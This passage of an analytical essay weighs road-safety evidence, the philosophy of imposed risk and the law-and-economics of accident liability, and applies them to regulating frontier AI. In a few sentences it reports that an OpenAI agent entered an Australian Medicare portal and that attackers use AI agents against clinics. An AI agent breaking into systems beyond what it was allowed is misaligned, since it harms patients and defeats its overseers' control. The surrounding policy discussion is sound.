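Canada's record makes it harder to blame big vehicles for the rise in American pedestrian deaths, because Canadians buy them too. "Trucks", a category that includes SUVs, minivans and buses, made up 88.0 per cent of new vehicles sold in Canada in 2025, according to Statistics Canada's *Springing into a new motor vehicle* (2026). The shift is less complete among all vehicles on the road. Statistics Canada classed 41.9 per cent of light vehicles in 2024 as multi-purpose vehicles, the group that includes SUVs, and 35.0 per cent as passenger cars. Yet Canada's pedestrian death rate fell by 13.8 per cent while the American rate rose by half.

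The Canadian and American fleets are more alike in vehicle type than in size. *A comparison of recent crash fatality trends* (Lyon, Delavary and Weast, 2025) cites reporting that Canadians have moved towards compact and subcompact SUVs while Americans have chosen larger ones. Canada's experience suggests that a country can fill its roads with SUVs and still avoid what happened in the United States, but given this difference in size, it does not prove that tall hoods are harmless.

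Lyon and colleagues looked for other explanations. The average American driver covers 14,049 miles a year, and the average Canadian 8,901. The share of workers who commute by public transport is more than twice as large in Canada. Canada's laws on seat belts, on phone use while driving and allowing speed cameras also cover a larger share of its population. In a statistical model of all road deaths, wider coverage by phone and camera laws was associated with fewer deaths. For pedestrian deaths, only the phone laws remained in the model, and the evidence for them was weak. The analysis uses only 29 yearly observations, 15 from one country and 14 from the other, so almost any other difference between the two could be responsible. The model predicts that the United States would have had fewer deaths under Canadian laws, but that deaths would still have trended upward.

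Canada's lead may also be narrowing. Canadian pedestrian deaths rose modestly in 2023, according to *The Deadly Rise of Giant Trucks*, a Pixel Envy blog post that draws on government data.

The Dutch and Irish increases in pedestrian deaths are weak evidence against European rules, because they amount to only 11 and 12 deaths. Chance alone moves a yearly count by roughly its square root, which is seven or eight deaths in the Netherlands and about six in Ireland, so a comparison of two single years can easily produce rises of this size. The Dutch pedestrian death rate was also less than a sixth of the American one in 2022. The rise in Dutch road deaths of all kinds, from 476 to 655, is more worrying because it is too large to put down to chance.

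The larger European countries provide a better test. Germany fines people for crossing an empty street on a red light, and its death rate fell by 36 per cent. Britain has no general jaywalking offence, and its rate fell by 6 per cent. France makes the driver's insurer pay for nearly every injured pedestrian, and its rate did not fall. All three applied much the same vehicle standards. The choice between burdening drivers and burdening pedestrians probably does not explain these differences alone.

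### Speed and the shape of the road

Speed is a stronger candidate. In *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, describes its analysis of 202 American crashes. A pedestrian's chance of dying was about 1 per cent when hit at 20 mph, 19 per cent at 35 mph and more than 80 per cent at 50 mph.

Height makes speed more dangerous. At 27 mph, the average in these crashes, a typical car had a 30 per cent chance of causing a serious injury and a typical pickup 62 per cent. Deaths followed the same pattern, but the effect of height on them was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few crashes. At any given speed, the risks from a typical American car were close to German figures, while those from a pickup were higher.

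European limits of 30 km/h (about 19 mph) keep most collisions at speeds that nearly everyone survives. The 25 mph limit common in American residential areas is less safe, but much safer than 35 mph. Cameras help enforce such limits. Lyon and colleagues cite a systematic review that found up to 44 per cent fewer deaths and serious injuries near speed cameras.

Many American pedestrians die on roads where nobody expects drivers to go slowly. Jackson and colleagues report that 63 per cent of pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened on arterials, the main roads that carry through traffic past shops and homes. About 62 per cent happened where there was no sidewalk, and three-quarters happened away from intersections. Police recorded speeding in only 8.1 per cent of the deaths. Even if they missed many cases, most of the drivers were probably within the limit, so lower limits or narrower roads would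 reduce much of the danger that stricter enforcement would leave in place.

The differences between American states also suggest that roads matter more than vehicle standards. Massachusetts had 1.07 pedestrian deaths per 100,000 people in 2025, and New Mexico had 4.27. Both states are under the same federal vehicle rules, yet this fourfold difference is wider than the one between the United States and the median country in the CDC comparison. Climate, income and the amount people walk must account for some of the difference between states.

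Road design nevertheless explains the high level of American deaths better than it explains the rise. The share of deaths that happened where there was no sidewalk was 63.7 per cent in 2015, slightly higher than in 2024, and the share away from intersections hardly changed. Darkness does not explain the rise well either. More than three-quarters of the deaths in 2024 happened after dark, but that share had risen only slightly by its peak in 2022. It also does not explain the difference between America and Canada, since nights are equally dark in both countries.

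Poverty may have contributed. Naumann and colleagues point out that more poor Americans now live in suburbs with few transport options and few safe places to walk. Santos and colleagues find that in California, poorer neighbourhoods suffer disproportionately and Black pedestrians die at several times the rate of white ones. Nobody knows how much of the rise comes from people walking more, because the United States lacks good national figures for miles walked.

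Pedestrians' own conduct matters too. In every age group under 75, the pedestrians who died were more likely to be over the drink-drive limit than the drivers who hit them. This is fair evidence for the view that pedestrians should take more responsibility. But it doesn't show that a law or a poster would have kept them sober, and a slower car is less likely to kill a pedestrian, drunk or sober.

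### After the jaywalking reforms

If the duty to cross at the proper place saves many lives, deaths should rise when a state stops enforcing it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an early version of his state's reform in 2021 because he feared exactly this, according to UC ITS's *Evaluating the Safety Effects of Decriminalizing Jaywalking on California Streets*. He signed a narrower bill the next year. The state counts collected by Jackson and colleagues now cover several years after three reforms:

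| Pedestrian deaths | Reform in force | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 2021 | 124 | 114 | 125 | 171 | 133 | 126 | 139 |
| Nevada | 2021 | 69 | 82 | 84 | 89 | 110 | 114 | 112 |
| California | 2023 | 1,020 | 1,026 | 1,120 | 1,208 | 1,099 | 1,067 | 828 |
| United States | – | 6,412 | 6,712 | 7,443 | 7,737 | 7,472 | 7,237 | 6,732 |

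Road deaths in California, Nevada and Virginia can't settle the debate over reform. California's deaths fell by 31 per cent between 2022 and 2025, compared with about 10 per cent in the rest of the country, which supporters of reform could cite as evidence. Opponents could point to Nevada, where the yearly average for 2022 to 2025 was 41 per cent higher than in 2019 and 2020. On the same measure, deaths rose by 20 per cent in Virginia and 11 per cent nationally. The three states have different roads and population growth, and each reform coincided with the end of the pandemic, which changed how people travelled.

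The reforms may also have changed behaviour very little. In *The Progress of Jaywalking Reform*, written for a group that campaigns for such laws, Schmitt found no noticeable effect in the first year or so and warned that the data were noisy. A Virginia reporter told Schmitt that most residents had probably not heard of the change, in which case it can't have led them to cross differently.

Better evidence is coming slowly. The crash data in Santos and colleagues' study end in 2022, just before California's law took effect, and the University of California still lists its separate evaluation as in progress. The law, as published in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), requires the highway patrol to report on pedestrian safety by January 1, 2028. For now, nobody has shown that enforcing the pedestrian's duty saved lives or that relaxing it led to more deaths.

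### From roads to frontier AI

Lower speeds protect people whether or not they are careful. Safer vehicles help too, but less than their advocates sometimes imply. A century of telling pedestrians to keep out of the way did not prevent the recent rise in American pedestrian deaths. The evidence supports reducing danger at its source, but it doesn't prove that every rule on the technology is worth having. How well this applies to frontier AI depends on how similar its dangers are to those of road traffic.

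The argument for making developers adapt, rather than the public, is stronger for AI than for roads because there are few AI developers. A speed limit works only if millions of drivers obey it every day, and thousands of local authorities decide how wide the streets are. A safeguard added by one frontier developer can cover all its customers. This advantage disappears with downloadable models such as DeepSeek's, because users can remove the safeguards. Regulators then have to deal with many users, some of whom, unlike most drivers, are trying to cause harm.

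Harm from AI is much harder to see and count than road deaths. Police report road deaths, and the US government tries to record every one on a public road. Even with this data, researchers can't fully explain why American road deaths rose. The Australian health agency may not have known about the break-in at its Medicare portal for twelve weeks, and a small clinic might never discover one. This weakens the lesson for regulators, who could impose a rule on developers and have no reliable way to tell whether it worked. It is a bigger problem for the opposite approach, because people can't protect themselves against something they don't know about.

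Societies also get many chances to learn from road crashes. Hu and colleagues could study nearly 18,000 of them, and a city can lower a speed limit, count injuries for a few years and then revise the limit. Fraud and small break-ins are also common enough to learn from in this way. An engineered pandemic is not, because the first one could kill more people than decades of traffic. The road record is therefore poor evidence about risks of that kind, which need limits set in advance, as a later section discusses. Even for smaller harms, this way of learning may be too slow, because AI developers may replace their models several times in the five years that California has allowed for judging its jaywalking law.

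Avoiding traffic is difficult, but avoiding AI is usually harder, which strengthens the lesson. A pedestrian can sometimes take a quieter street, but a patient whose clinic keeps electronic records has no comparable choice, and neither does a woman whose face appears in other people's photographs. However, while no amount of training helps a pedestrian survive being hit by a pickup at 50 mph, a security update can completely stop a particular attack on software, and the supplier may install it automatically. That weakens the lesson for cyberattacks, though not for cloned voices or engineered diseases.

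Whether a mistake can be undone depends mostly on how the developer releases the model. Wide American roads will stay wide for decades, and a tall pickup sold today may still be on the road in fifteen years. If a company hosts its own model, it can change or withdraw it within hours, so there is less need to get every rule right beforehand. The need is greater for a downloadable model than for any car, because a carmaker can recall a faulty vehicle but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The damage also varies in how reversible it is, from stolen money, which a bank can refund, to the clinic's leaked records, which nobody can make private again.

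The main weakness of the lesson from roads is that AI attacks cross borders easily. A car has to be present to hurt anyone, so the EU can keep American pickups off its roads, and dangerous roads in New Mexico don't put Swedish pedestrians at risk. Strict Australian rules for Australian developers would not have stopped an American company's agent from entering the Medicare portal, but good defences make a clinic safer from attackers in any country. A country that builds no frontier models therefore has more reason to spend money on protecting its own systems than road deaths suggest, at least until the countries that do build them agree on common rules.

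## Whether it matters that non-users did not choose the risk

Reducing danger at its source saves lives on the road, but that alone does not mean that whoever creates a danger owes its reduction to anyone. Some philosophers and lawyers think there is such a debt, because non-users never agreed to the risk. A full version of their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on another person must be able to justify it to her.
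2. Her consent can justify it, and so can a share in the benefits or the fact that she imposes a similar risk in return.
3. A non-user may have given no consent, receive little benefit and impose no such risk.
4. In that case, whoever imposes the risk should bear the burden of preventing the harm.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a large enough gain for strangers can outweigh any loss to one person. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, tests this approach with the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or vent the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the manager sends the repairman and ten if he vents the gas. Hansson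 thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one man. Not everyone will agree, since the neighbours did not choose the risk either.

Risks are hard to justify to each person because almost everything we do endangers somebody. Hansson points out that if a risk needed the actual consent of everyone exposed, any resident could veto all driving in her town. So the right not to be put at risk must be overridden in some cases, and the dispute is about which ones.

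Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, have studied this question most closely. They hold that an act is right only if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. They compare one person's complaint with another's instead of adding complaints together, so a million headaches never outweigh a death. But they disagree about how to measure a complaint when nobody knows who will suffer.

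Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends imposing small risks on many people with an example that Rüger (2018) retells in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another has a 99.9 per cent chance of protecting each child completely and otherwise does nothing, so about 1,000 children will die. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child in advance and the safe one only 8. Frick would choose the risky vaccine, because we could then tell every child that we did what was best for her when we had to decide. Other contractualists would choose the safe one, because they look at how things will turn out, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one who lives with a paralysed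 leg.

Rüger replies with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you can decide which boxes he shoots at. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, he will kill the woman inside. If he shoots at the 25 stronger boxes, the splinters will disfigure the people inside but kill nobody. Death counts as 0, a disfigured life as 9.5 and an unharmed life as 10. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has slightly better prospects when the villain shoots at the weak box (about 9.62, against 9.52), so on Frick's method you may let him kill the person inside. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make the difference, and it is hard to disagree.

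Even if Frick is right, his defence does not cover every non-user. Each child in his example gains from the risky vaccine, but some non-users bear only the risk of an AI system, and a company can't tell them that it did what was best for them.

### What choice adds

People seem to accept much larger risks when they choose them. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits. Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks, such as skiing, that are about 1,000 times as great as the involuntary risks it tolerates for a similar benefit.

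That figure depends on the assumption that a society accepts whatever risks it has lived with. But people may live with a danger because they don't know about it or can't stop it. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly which risks they found acceptable, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Their 76 respondents, recruited through the League of Women Voters, rated 30 activities and technologies and thought most were too risky as they stood. Tolerance also varied with other qualities of a risk, such as how new it was and how well it was understood. Imposed risks often have several of these qualities, so Starr's factor of 1,000 probably measures more than the effect of choice. But when researchers repeated the survey almost forty years later with a more diverse group of Americans, people's dread of a risk was more closely tied to whether it was involuntary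 than it had been in 1978.

Starr's statistics and the surveys record which risks people tolerate, not which risks others are justified in imposing on them, so they could not settle whether choice matters morally. But there is a moral reason to care about choice. A climber can weigh the danger of a mountain against the value of the climb to her, which she knows better than anyone else. If someone else imposes an equal danger on her, she loses the chance to make that decision as well as some of her safety.

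In practice, people's consent to risk is often poor. Workers take dangerous jobs because they need the money, and few customers read the warnings they accept. This doesn't weaken the non-user's claim, but it suggests that some users have a similar one, because they did not really choose the risk either.

### Risks in return and shared benefits

The legal scholar George Fletcher based his theory of accident law on the idea that people owe each other roughly equal security. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) argues that a victim has a right to compensation when her injury comes from a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one greater than, and different in kind from, any she imposes on the other party. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither pilot owes the other compensation for an ordinary collision. A homeowner under the flight path can't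 endanger the aircraft, so she has a claim if it crashes on her house, even if the pilot was careful.

Fletcher finds the same pattern in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. If the neighbourhood had been full of mills and reservoirs, the owners would all have exposed one another to flooding, and on this theory the neighbour would have had no special claim. The theory also fits road traffic, where drivers expose one another to risk, but a pedestrian faces far more danger from a car than she poses to its driver.

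Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral basis for this principle and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from it. If a hiker climbs a fence and ignores a siren to watch blasting in a quarry, the risk is entirely one-way, but she could have stayed out. A patient in an ambulance imposes no risk on its driver, but he is driving fast for her benefit. Slavny's criticism seriously weakens the case for non-users if that case rests entirely on reciprocity, but it does much less to weaken a claim by someone who could not avoid the risk and gains little from it.

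Many non-users do gain something, however. Someone who never drives still eats food that arrives by lorry. Hansson builds a rule in stages to account for this. If every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, strangers could not drive near her. So Hansson allows people to exchange risks, first of the same kind, as when she may drive too, and then of different kinds. She may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while a distant factory endangers other people to make something she uses. But this would still let a society give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class that gained only slightly from belonging to that society. To exclude this, Hansson's final rule allows exposing a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

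Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, points out that if that system covered all of society, regulators could never add up the risks and benefits of everything at once. In later work Hansson proposes assessing one sector at a time, such as transport or health care. The Amish, a religious community that rejects much modern technology, are a problem for this proposal because traffic endangers them and they hardly use modern transport. Hansson's rule would seem to forbid it for their sake.

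Counting indirect benefits generously could also excuse nearly any industrial hazard, because almost everyone in a rich country is better off for living among industry. A benefit should count only if it depends on taking the risk. Lorries bring the pedestrian's food, for example, but they could still bring it with better brakes, so the food should not count as a benefit of the risk from poor brakes.

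### From a claim to a duty to adapt

A non-user can have a good complaint without the person endangering her having to change anything. Fletcher's theory entitles her to compensation after an injury but explicitly does not let her stop the activity, because society may need some people to run larger risks than others. In the terms of the clinic example, the party that creates the risk bears the burden of paying, but not necessarily the burden of adapting. Even the duty to pay has exceptions, such as for someone who could not have known of the danger.

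*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) shows that it can matter whether compensation goes to everyone in advance or to the victims afterwards. In its example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel, loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Each of the ten million people under the flight paths had a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury, so about ten injuries were predictable. Contractualists who discount complaints by their probability would permit the flights, since Jeb's complaint in advance was tiny and travellers would lose a great deal without them. But if full compensation for the injury is $500,000, the same discounting implies that paying everyone 50 cents in advance is as good as paying each victim $500,000. Endörfer says it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents. The flights may be permissible,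 but Jeb still has a claim to full compensation.

Morgan-Knapp comes closer to supporting a duty to adapt. On this view, people who can expect to lose from an activity may reasonably refuse it, and regulators should allow it only on terms that leave nobody expecting to lose. For gas drilling, regulators could demand stronger well linings than a cost-benefit analysis would justify. They could also make the companies share their profits with the neighbours or pay into a fund for future victims, so a company could sometimes pay instead of adapting.

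Money compensates poorly for death or a leaked diagnosis. Morgan-Knapp notes that later payments can't make up for a risk of being killed almost instantly. The argument for making the imposer adapt is therefore strongest for harms that nobody can repair. It also assumes that the imposer can prevent them. If the exposed person could prevent the harm far more cheaply, as the next section discusses, fairness might require the imposer to pay for her precautions instead of taking its own.

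### How spaceflight rules treat passengers and bystanders

American rules on commercial spaceflight distinguish people who choose a danger from people who do not. The company must tell each passenger in writing about every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure her, and warn her that there are also unknown hazards. It must also tell her that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for people, according to the text of the rule on the legal website Counsel Stack. The FAA, the federal aviation regulator, calls this an informed-consent regime. The passenger also waives claims and takes responsibility for the danger under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreement for Waiver of Claims and Assumption of Responsibility* (2016).

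Nobody asks the people on the ground to sign anything. Instead, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Requirements* cap their risk from debris, toxic gas and explosions. A casualty means a death or serious injury, and the limits in force in August 2026 were these:

| Who is exposed | How they come to be exposed | Highest chance of a casualty for one person, per launch | Highest expected casualties for the group, per launch |
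|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Chooses to fly after written warnings | No numerical limit | No numerical limit |
| Worker at or near the launch site who is not part of the launch | Has essential work to do there | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Other members of the public, outside aircraft | Happens to be within reach of the hazard | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

At the group limit, one launch in 10,000 would injure or kill a member of the public on average. The limits therefore don't give a bystander the veto she would have under a strict rule of consent. But they protect her in a way that cost-benefit analysis would not, because a company can't exceed them by showing that a launch is very profitable. The individual limit also prevents the company from concentrating most of the danger on one household.

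The reason for the limit is less satisfactory. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* reports that the FAA decided launches should not expose the public to more than "normal background risk", which it defined as the risks people voluntarily accept in daily life. But someone who accepts the danger of driving to work has not agreed to an equal danger from a rocket. The limits also apply to each launch separately, whereas British regulators set theirs by the year. A person exposed to the maximum risk a hundred times in a year would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000.

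The limits also do not place the whole burden of adapting on the company. It can meet them with a system that ends a flight when the rocket strays, but it can also keep people out of the danger area. Aircraft then have to go around, and a family may have to leave the beach. The limits restrict the remaining danger without specifying who must adapt, although the company has to arrange the closure and prove that it has met them.

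### Who imposes the risks of frontier AI

The argument fits the Australian Medicare break-in well. OpenAI's own agent entered the portal, and Australian patients imposed no comparable risk on OpenAI.

The small clinic is a harder case because a hacker chose to attack it. The hacker is the main wrongdoer, and a developer can reasonably object that it didn't impose the risk, just as a carmaker doesn't impose the risk of a getaway car. But a developer that releases a model without good safeguards, knowing it can run such attacks, makes the clinic less safe for the developer's own benefit. Once attackers are known to use AI agents this way, the developer can't easily claim it didn't know. So it probably has some duty to the clinic, though a weaker one than OpenAI has for an agent it ran itself.

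Another problem is that Frick's method needs an estimate of probability before it can discount anyone's complaint. Engineers can estimate where a rocket's debris will fall, but nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a model will help to cause an epidemic. Hansson observes that, for people who are not experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. A developer that calls its risk negligible based on its own guess has not yet given non-users much justification for exposing them to it.

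### Medicine, delay and the spread of AI

Non-users may gain a great deal from AI. If a model leads to a cure, it could save a patient who has never used a chatbot, and a safeguard that delays the cure would put her in danger.

Suppose a patient's disease gives her a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year, and a safeguard delays the cure by six months. The delay adds a 1 in 200 chance of death, so the safeguard is in her interest only if it removes a larger risk from AI. For a healthy young man with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying from the same disease, the delay adds only a 1 in 200,000 chance. If the safeguard removes a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI will kill either of them, it is in his interest but not in hers. A contractualist who compares their complaints might well side with the patient. This is a serious argument against slowing AI development as a whole.

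One reply is that no company gave the patient her disease, while a company would be creating the risk from AI. Many people think it is worse to impose a danger than to be slow in removing one, though utilitarians reject that distinction. A less controversial reply is that a benefit can justify a risk only if getting the benefit requires taking the risk. Filters that stop an agent from breaking into clinics need not delay a cure, so the patient loses nothing if the developer adds them. Some biological safeguards are different, because knowledge that helps a researcher design a drug may also help someone make a weapon. In those cases the patient's claim deserves real weight, and giving vetted researchers access that the public lacks could protect both her and the people at risk.

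Hansson's rule also requires that the benefits reach the people exposed to the risk. AI could make a country richer on average and still fail this test if break-ins harmed a rural clinic's patients while the new treatments went to city hospitals. Morgan-Knapp's remedy would be to share the gains, perhaps by having developers pay for the clinic's defences.

If almost everyone became a user, the argument would weaken in one respect, because more people would share in the benefits. But they would not have consented to every risk. A teacher who uses a chatbot to plan lessons has not agreed to let somebody else's agent try to guess her doctor's passwords. She also does not endanger the company that built that agent, so the risk remains one-way. The risk could become reciprocal if most people ran agents that sometimes damaged strangers' systems. Those people would be like Fletcher's motorists,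 with little to complain about when an ordinary accident happened. Children and people who ran no agents would still face a one-way risk, as pedestrians do.

### Elections as consent

A government can't negotiate every risk with every resident, so a vote seems like the natural substitute. If an elected legislature permits the release of a powerful model after a proper debate, even opponents have some reason to accept the decision, because they had a say and can try to reverse it.

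But a decision can have authority over people who did not consent to it. A majority could vote to take the benefits of a technology and leave a minority with the danger, which Hansson's condition of fairness excludes. Voters also choose between parties on dozens of issues, and children can't vote at all. American voters elected the legislators who allowed commercial space launches, yet the government still limits the risk to each bystander and does not treat her vote as a waiver of that protection.

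Elections are a particularly weak form of consent when the harm crosses a border. Australians had no vote on the American laws that governed OpenAI when its agent entered their Medicare portal. An international agreement would help, but many of the people exposed to the risk would still live under governments they did not choose.

### Why opinion polls do not settle it

If public opinion were a kind of consent, Americans would seem to be withholding it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 8, 2026) reports a poll in which 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

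Neither question asked people to accept or refuse a particular risk. Someone can worry about human survival and still want AI research to continue because she hopes it will help her sick child. The answer "too fast" also doesn't show who a respondent thinks should adapt. One respondent may want stricter rules for developers, while another may want schools and employers to have more time to prepare.

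The disagreement between Starr and Fischhoff's group also applies to these polls. Millions of Americans use AI but tell pollsters that it worries them. Starr's method would count the use as acceptance, while the survey method would give more weight to the worry. Using a chatbot is at best evidence that people accept its risks to themselves, not that they accept the risks from other people's AI systems.

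Even a favourable poll would not amount to consent, because one person can't give up another's claim. If 90 per cent of Americans said they were content with the risks of AI, a patient in the other 10 per cent would still be entitled to ask why a company had exposed her records. The polls are better evidence about politics, and they suggest that many voters would support a slower pace. A government that wants to make the public carry more of the risk will have to persuade them.

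## Who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost

A person who never agreed to a risk may still be the one who can avoid it most easily. A pedestrian with every right to complain about fast traffic can sometimes save her own life by waiting ten seconds. Economists who study accident law add the cost of accidents to the cost of preventing them and look for the arrangement with the smallest total. That arrangement often requires whoever creates the danger to adapt, but this depends on the costs in each case.

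### Harm has two sides

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that protecting one party from harm also harms another: "To avoid the harm to B would be to inflict harm on A." He was objecting to the view, then common among economists, that a factory whose smoke damages its neighbours should pay for the damage, pay a tax on the smoke or move away. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor at work. Restricting the machinery would allow more doctoring but mean fewer sweets, so somebody has to decide which loss is worse.

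In the paper's best-known example, cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. The first steer destroys $1 of crops a year, the second another $2, the third another $3 and the fourth another $4. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, he will keep a third steer only if it earns him at least $3 more than his other costs. If he owes nothing, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the third steer, so keeping it still means forgoing $3. The herd ends up the same size under either rule, and the rule affects only which of the two is richer. With four steers, a $9 fence costs less than $10 of ruined crops, so the fence gets built whoever has to pay for it.

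This result requires bargaining to cost nothing. Two neighbours can come close to that, but most non-users can't. A patient, for example, can't negotiate with every developer whose model might help someone break into her clinic.

Coase's point also differs from Fletcher's idea of reciprocal risks, though the two are easy to confuse. Coase's point holds even when all the danger runs one way, because preventing a harm always costs somebody something. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, warns against reading more into it than that. A victim has to be present to get hurt, but this doesn't make the idea of harm ambiguous.

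### The cheapest cost avoider

When people can't bargain, a court or legislature has to choose for them. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the cost should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest total cost. In a survey of the field, Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) note that this party may be the injurer, the victim or a third person. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Calabresi wanted this test to replace fault as the main basis of accident law. He also wanted to count the costs of spreading losses and running the legal system, as well as those of accidents and precautions.

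Suppose an AI model causes expected harm of $100 million a year to 5 million bystanders, or $20 each. For $20 million, the developer can add a safeguard that prevents $70 million of the harm. Each bystander can instead protect herself for $10, which costs $50 million in total and prevents $60 million of the harm. If the developer and all the bystanders act, they prevent only $85 million, because the two precautions stop some of the same attacks. The last column shows the totals if the developer's safeguard costs $70 million instead.

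| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions ($m) | Harm that remains ($m) | Total ($m) | Total if the safeguard costs $70m ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Developer | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Bystanders | 50 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Both | 70 | 15 | 85 | 135 |

With the cheap safeguard, the developer alone should act. If the bystanders acted too, they would spend $50 million to prevent another $15 million in harm, which would be worthwhile only if self-protection cost less than $3 per person. With the expensive safeguard, the bystanders alone should act. The answer changes when the safeguard costs $60 million.

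Knowing who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost doesn't settle who should pay. When the bystanders are the cheaper avoiders, they spend $50 million and still suffer $40 million of harm. The law could leave them with the whole $90 million, make the developer refund everyone's $10, or make it also compensate them for the harm, so that it bore the full $90 million without changing its model. When the developer is the cheaper avoider, the law could in theory make the bystanders buy the safeguard, as Coase's farmer might pay the cattle-raiser. In each case the total is the same whoever pays, so the choice of who pays has to rest on considerations of fairness, such as the non-user's claim to compensation.

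Compensation can still affect who takes precautions. If the developer fully compensated bystanders whether or not they had protected themselves, they would have no financial reason to spend the $10. Courts address this with contributory negligence, a rule that denies or reduces compensation for victims who took too little care. Each bystander would then spend $10 to keep her claim, and the developer would pay for the remaining $40 million of harm.

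In real life, nobody has such a table. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, study cases in which either party could prevent an accident but neither knows the other's costs. Neither party can predict which of them a court will later decide could have prevented the accident at lower cost. When one takes precautions, the other is also less likely to have to pay. Each therefore has a reason to leave precautions to the other, and both take too few. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this the tragedy of common safety.

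A fine for omitting a required precaution avoids the problem, because the party owes the fine whether or not an accident follows. Another solution is to let whoever takes the precaution recover part of its cost from others who benefit. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa conclude that regulation does better than ordinary liability in these cases, but they assume an ideal regulator and set aside the danger that industry will capture it.

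### People near railway tracks

Railways are a clear case in which the people at risk should adapt. A loaded freight train may need a mile to stop, and it can't swerve. Someone walking on the track can step off it in a few seconds. The railway could protect her by running every train at walking pace, but the trains would then be of little use. So it makes sense to tell people to keep off the tracks, even though the danger comes from the train. Streets are different because a driver can slow down without much inconvenience.

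The answer can change elsewhere on the same railway line. Where a school backs onto the track, a fence may cost less than relying on every child to be careful every day, and the railway can probably build it most cheaply.

People who live near a railway can do almost nothing about a leaking tank car. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) describes how liquefied chlorine can escape from a tank car and form a lethal cloud. One such accident happened in Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005. A railway can train its staff better, seal its cars, buy safer ones or choose another route. Any one resident is so unlikely to be hurt that most precautions aren't worth her while. She is the cheapest avoider of a different kind of railway accident, so who should adapt depends on the kind of accident, and the same is likely to be true of AI.

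### How careful to be, and how much to do

Accident law has two main rules for making people pay: negligence, under which an injurer pays only if she took too little care, and strict liability, under which she pays however careful she was. American courts often explain negligence with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which an injurer is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. In the worked example, a developer that omits the $20 million safeguard is negligent, because the safeguard would have prevented $70 million of expected harm. If the safeguard costs $70 million, B equals P times L and the developer is not negligent.

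Both rules can lead an injurer to take the right amount of care if courts set the standard correctly. Shavell's 1980 paper shows that they differ once the injurer also decides how much of the dangerous activity to do. Let *x* be her care, *y* her level of activity and *l*(*x*) the expected harm from each unit of activity. Let *a*(*x*, *y*) be what the activity is worth to her after paying for her care. Society does best when she maximises

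*a*(*x*, *y*) − *y* · *l*(*x*).

Under strict liability she pays for all the harm, so she also wants to maximise this. Under negligence she pays nothing once she has met the standard of care, so she maximises *a*(*x*, *y*) alone and does too much.

Shavell's later paper gives the example of a car trip on which proper care costs the driver $50 and the expected harm to other people is $70. A careful driver makes every trip worth more than $50 to him under negligence, but only those worth more than $120 under strict liability, where he also pays for the harm. Trips worth between $50 and $120 cost society more than they bring him, and negligence doesn't discourage them.

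The same gap appears with any decision that courts can't easily judge. A court may be able to find out how fast a driver was going, but probably not how often he checked his mirrors. Shavell's 1980 paper mentions a firm's spending on safety research, which matters a great deal for AI. A court could decide whether a developer should have run a well-known test before releasing a model. It would struggle to decide how many researchers the developer should have employed, or whether it should have trained the model at all. Strict liability leaves these decisions to the developer, which knows more than the court, and makes it pay if it gets them wrong.

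#### When victims can act too

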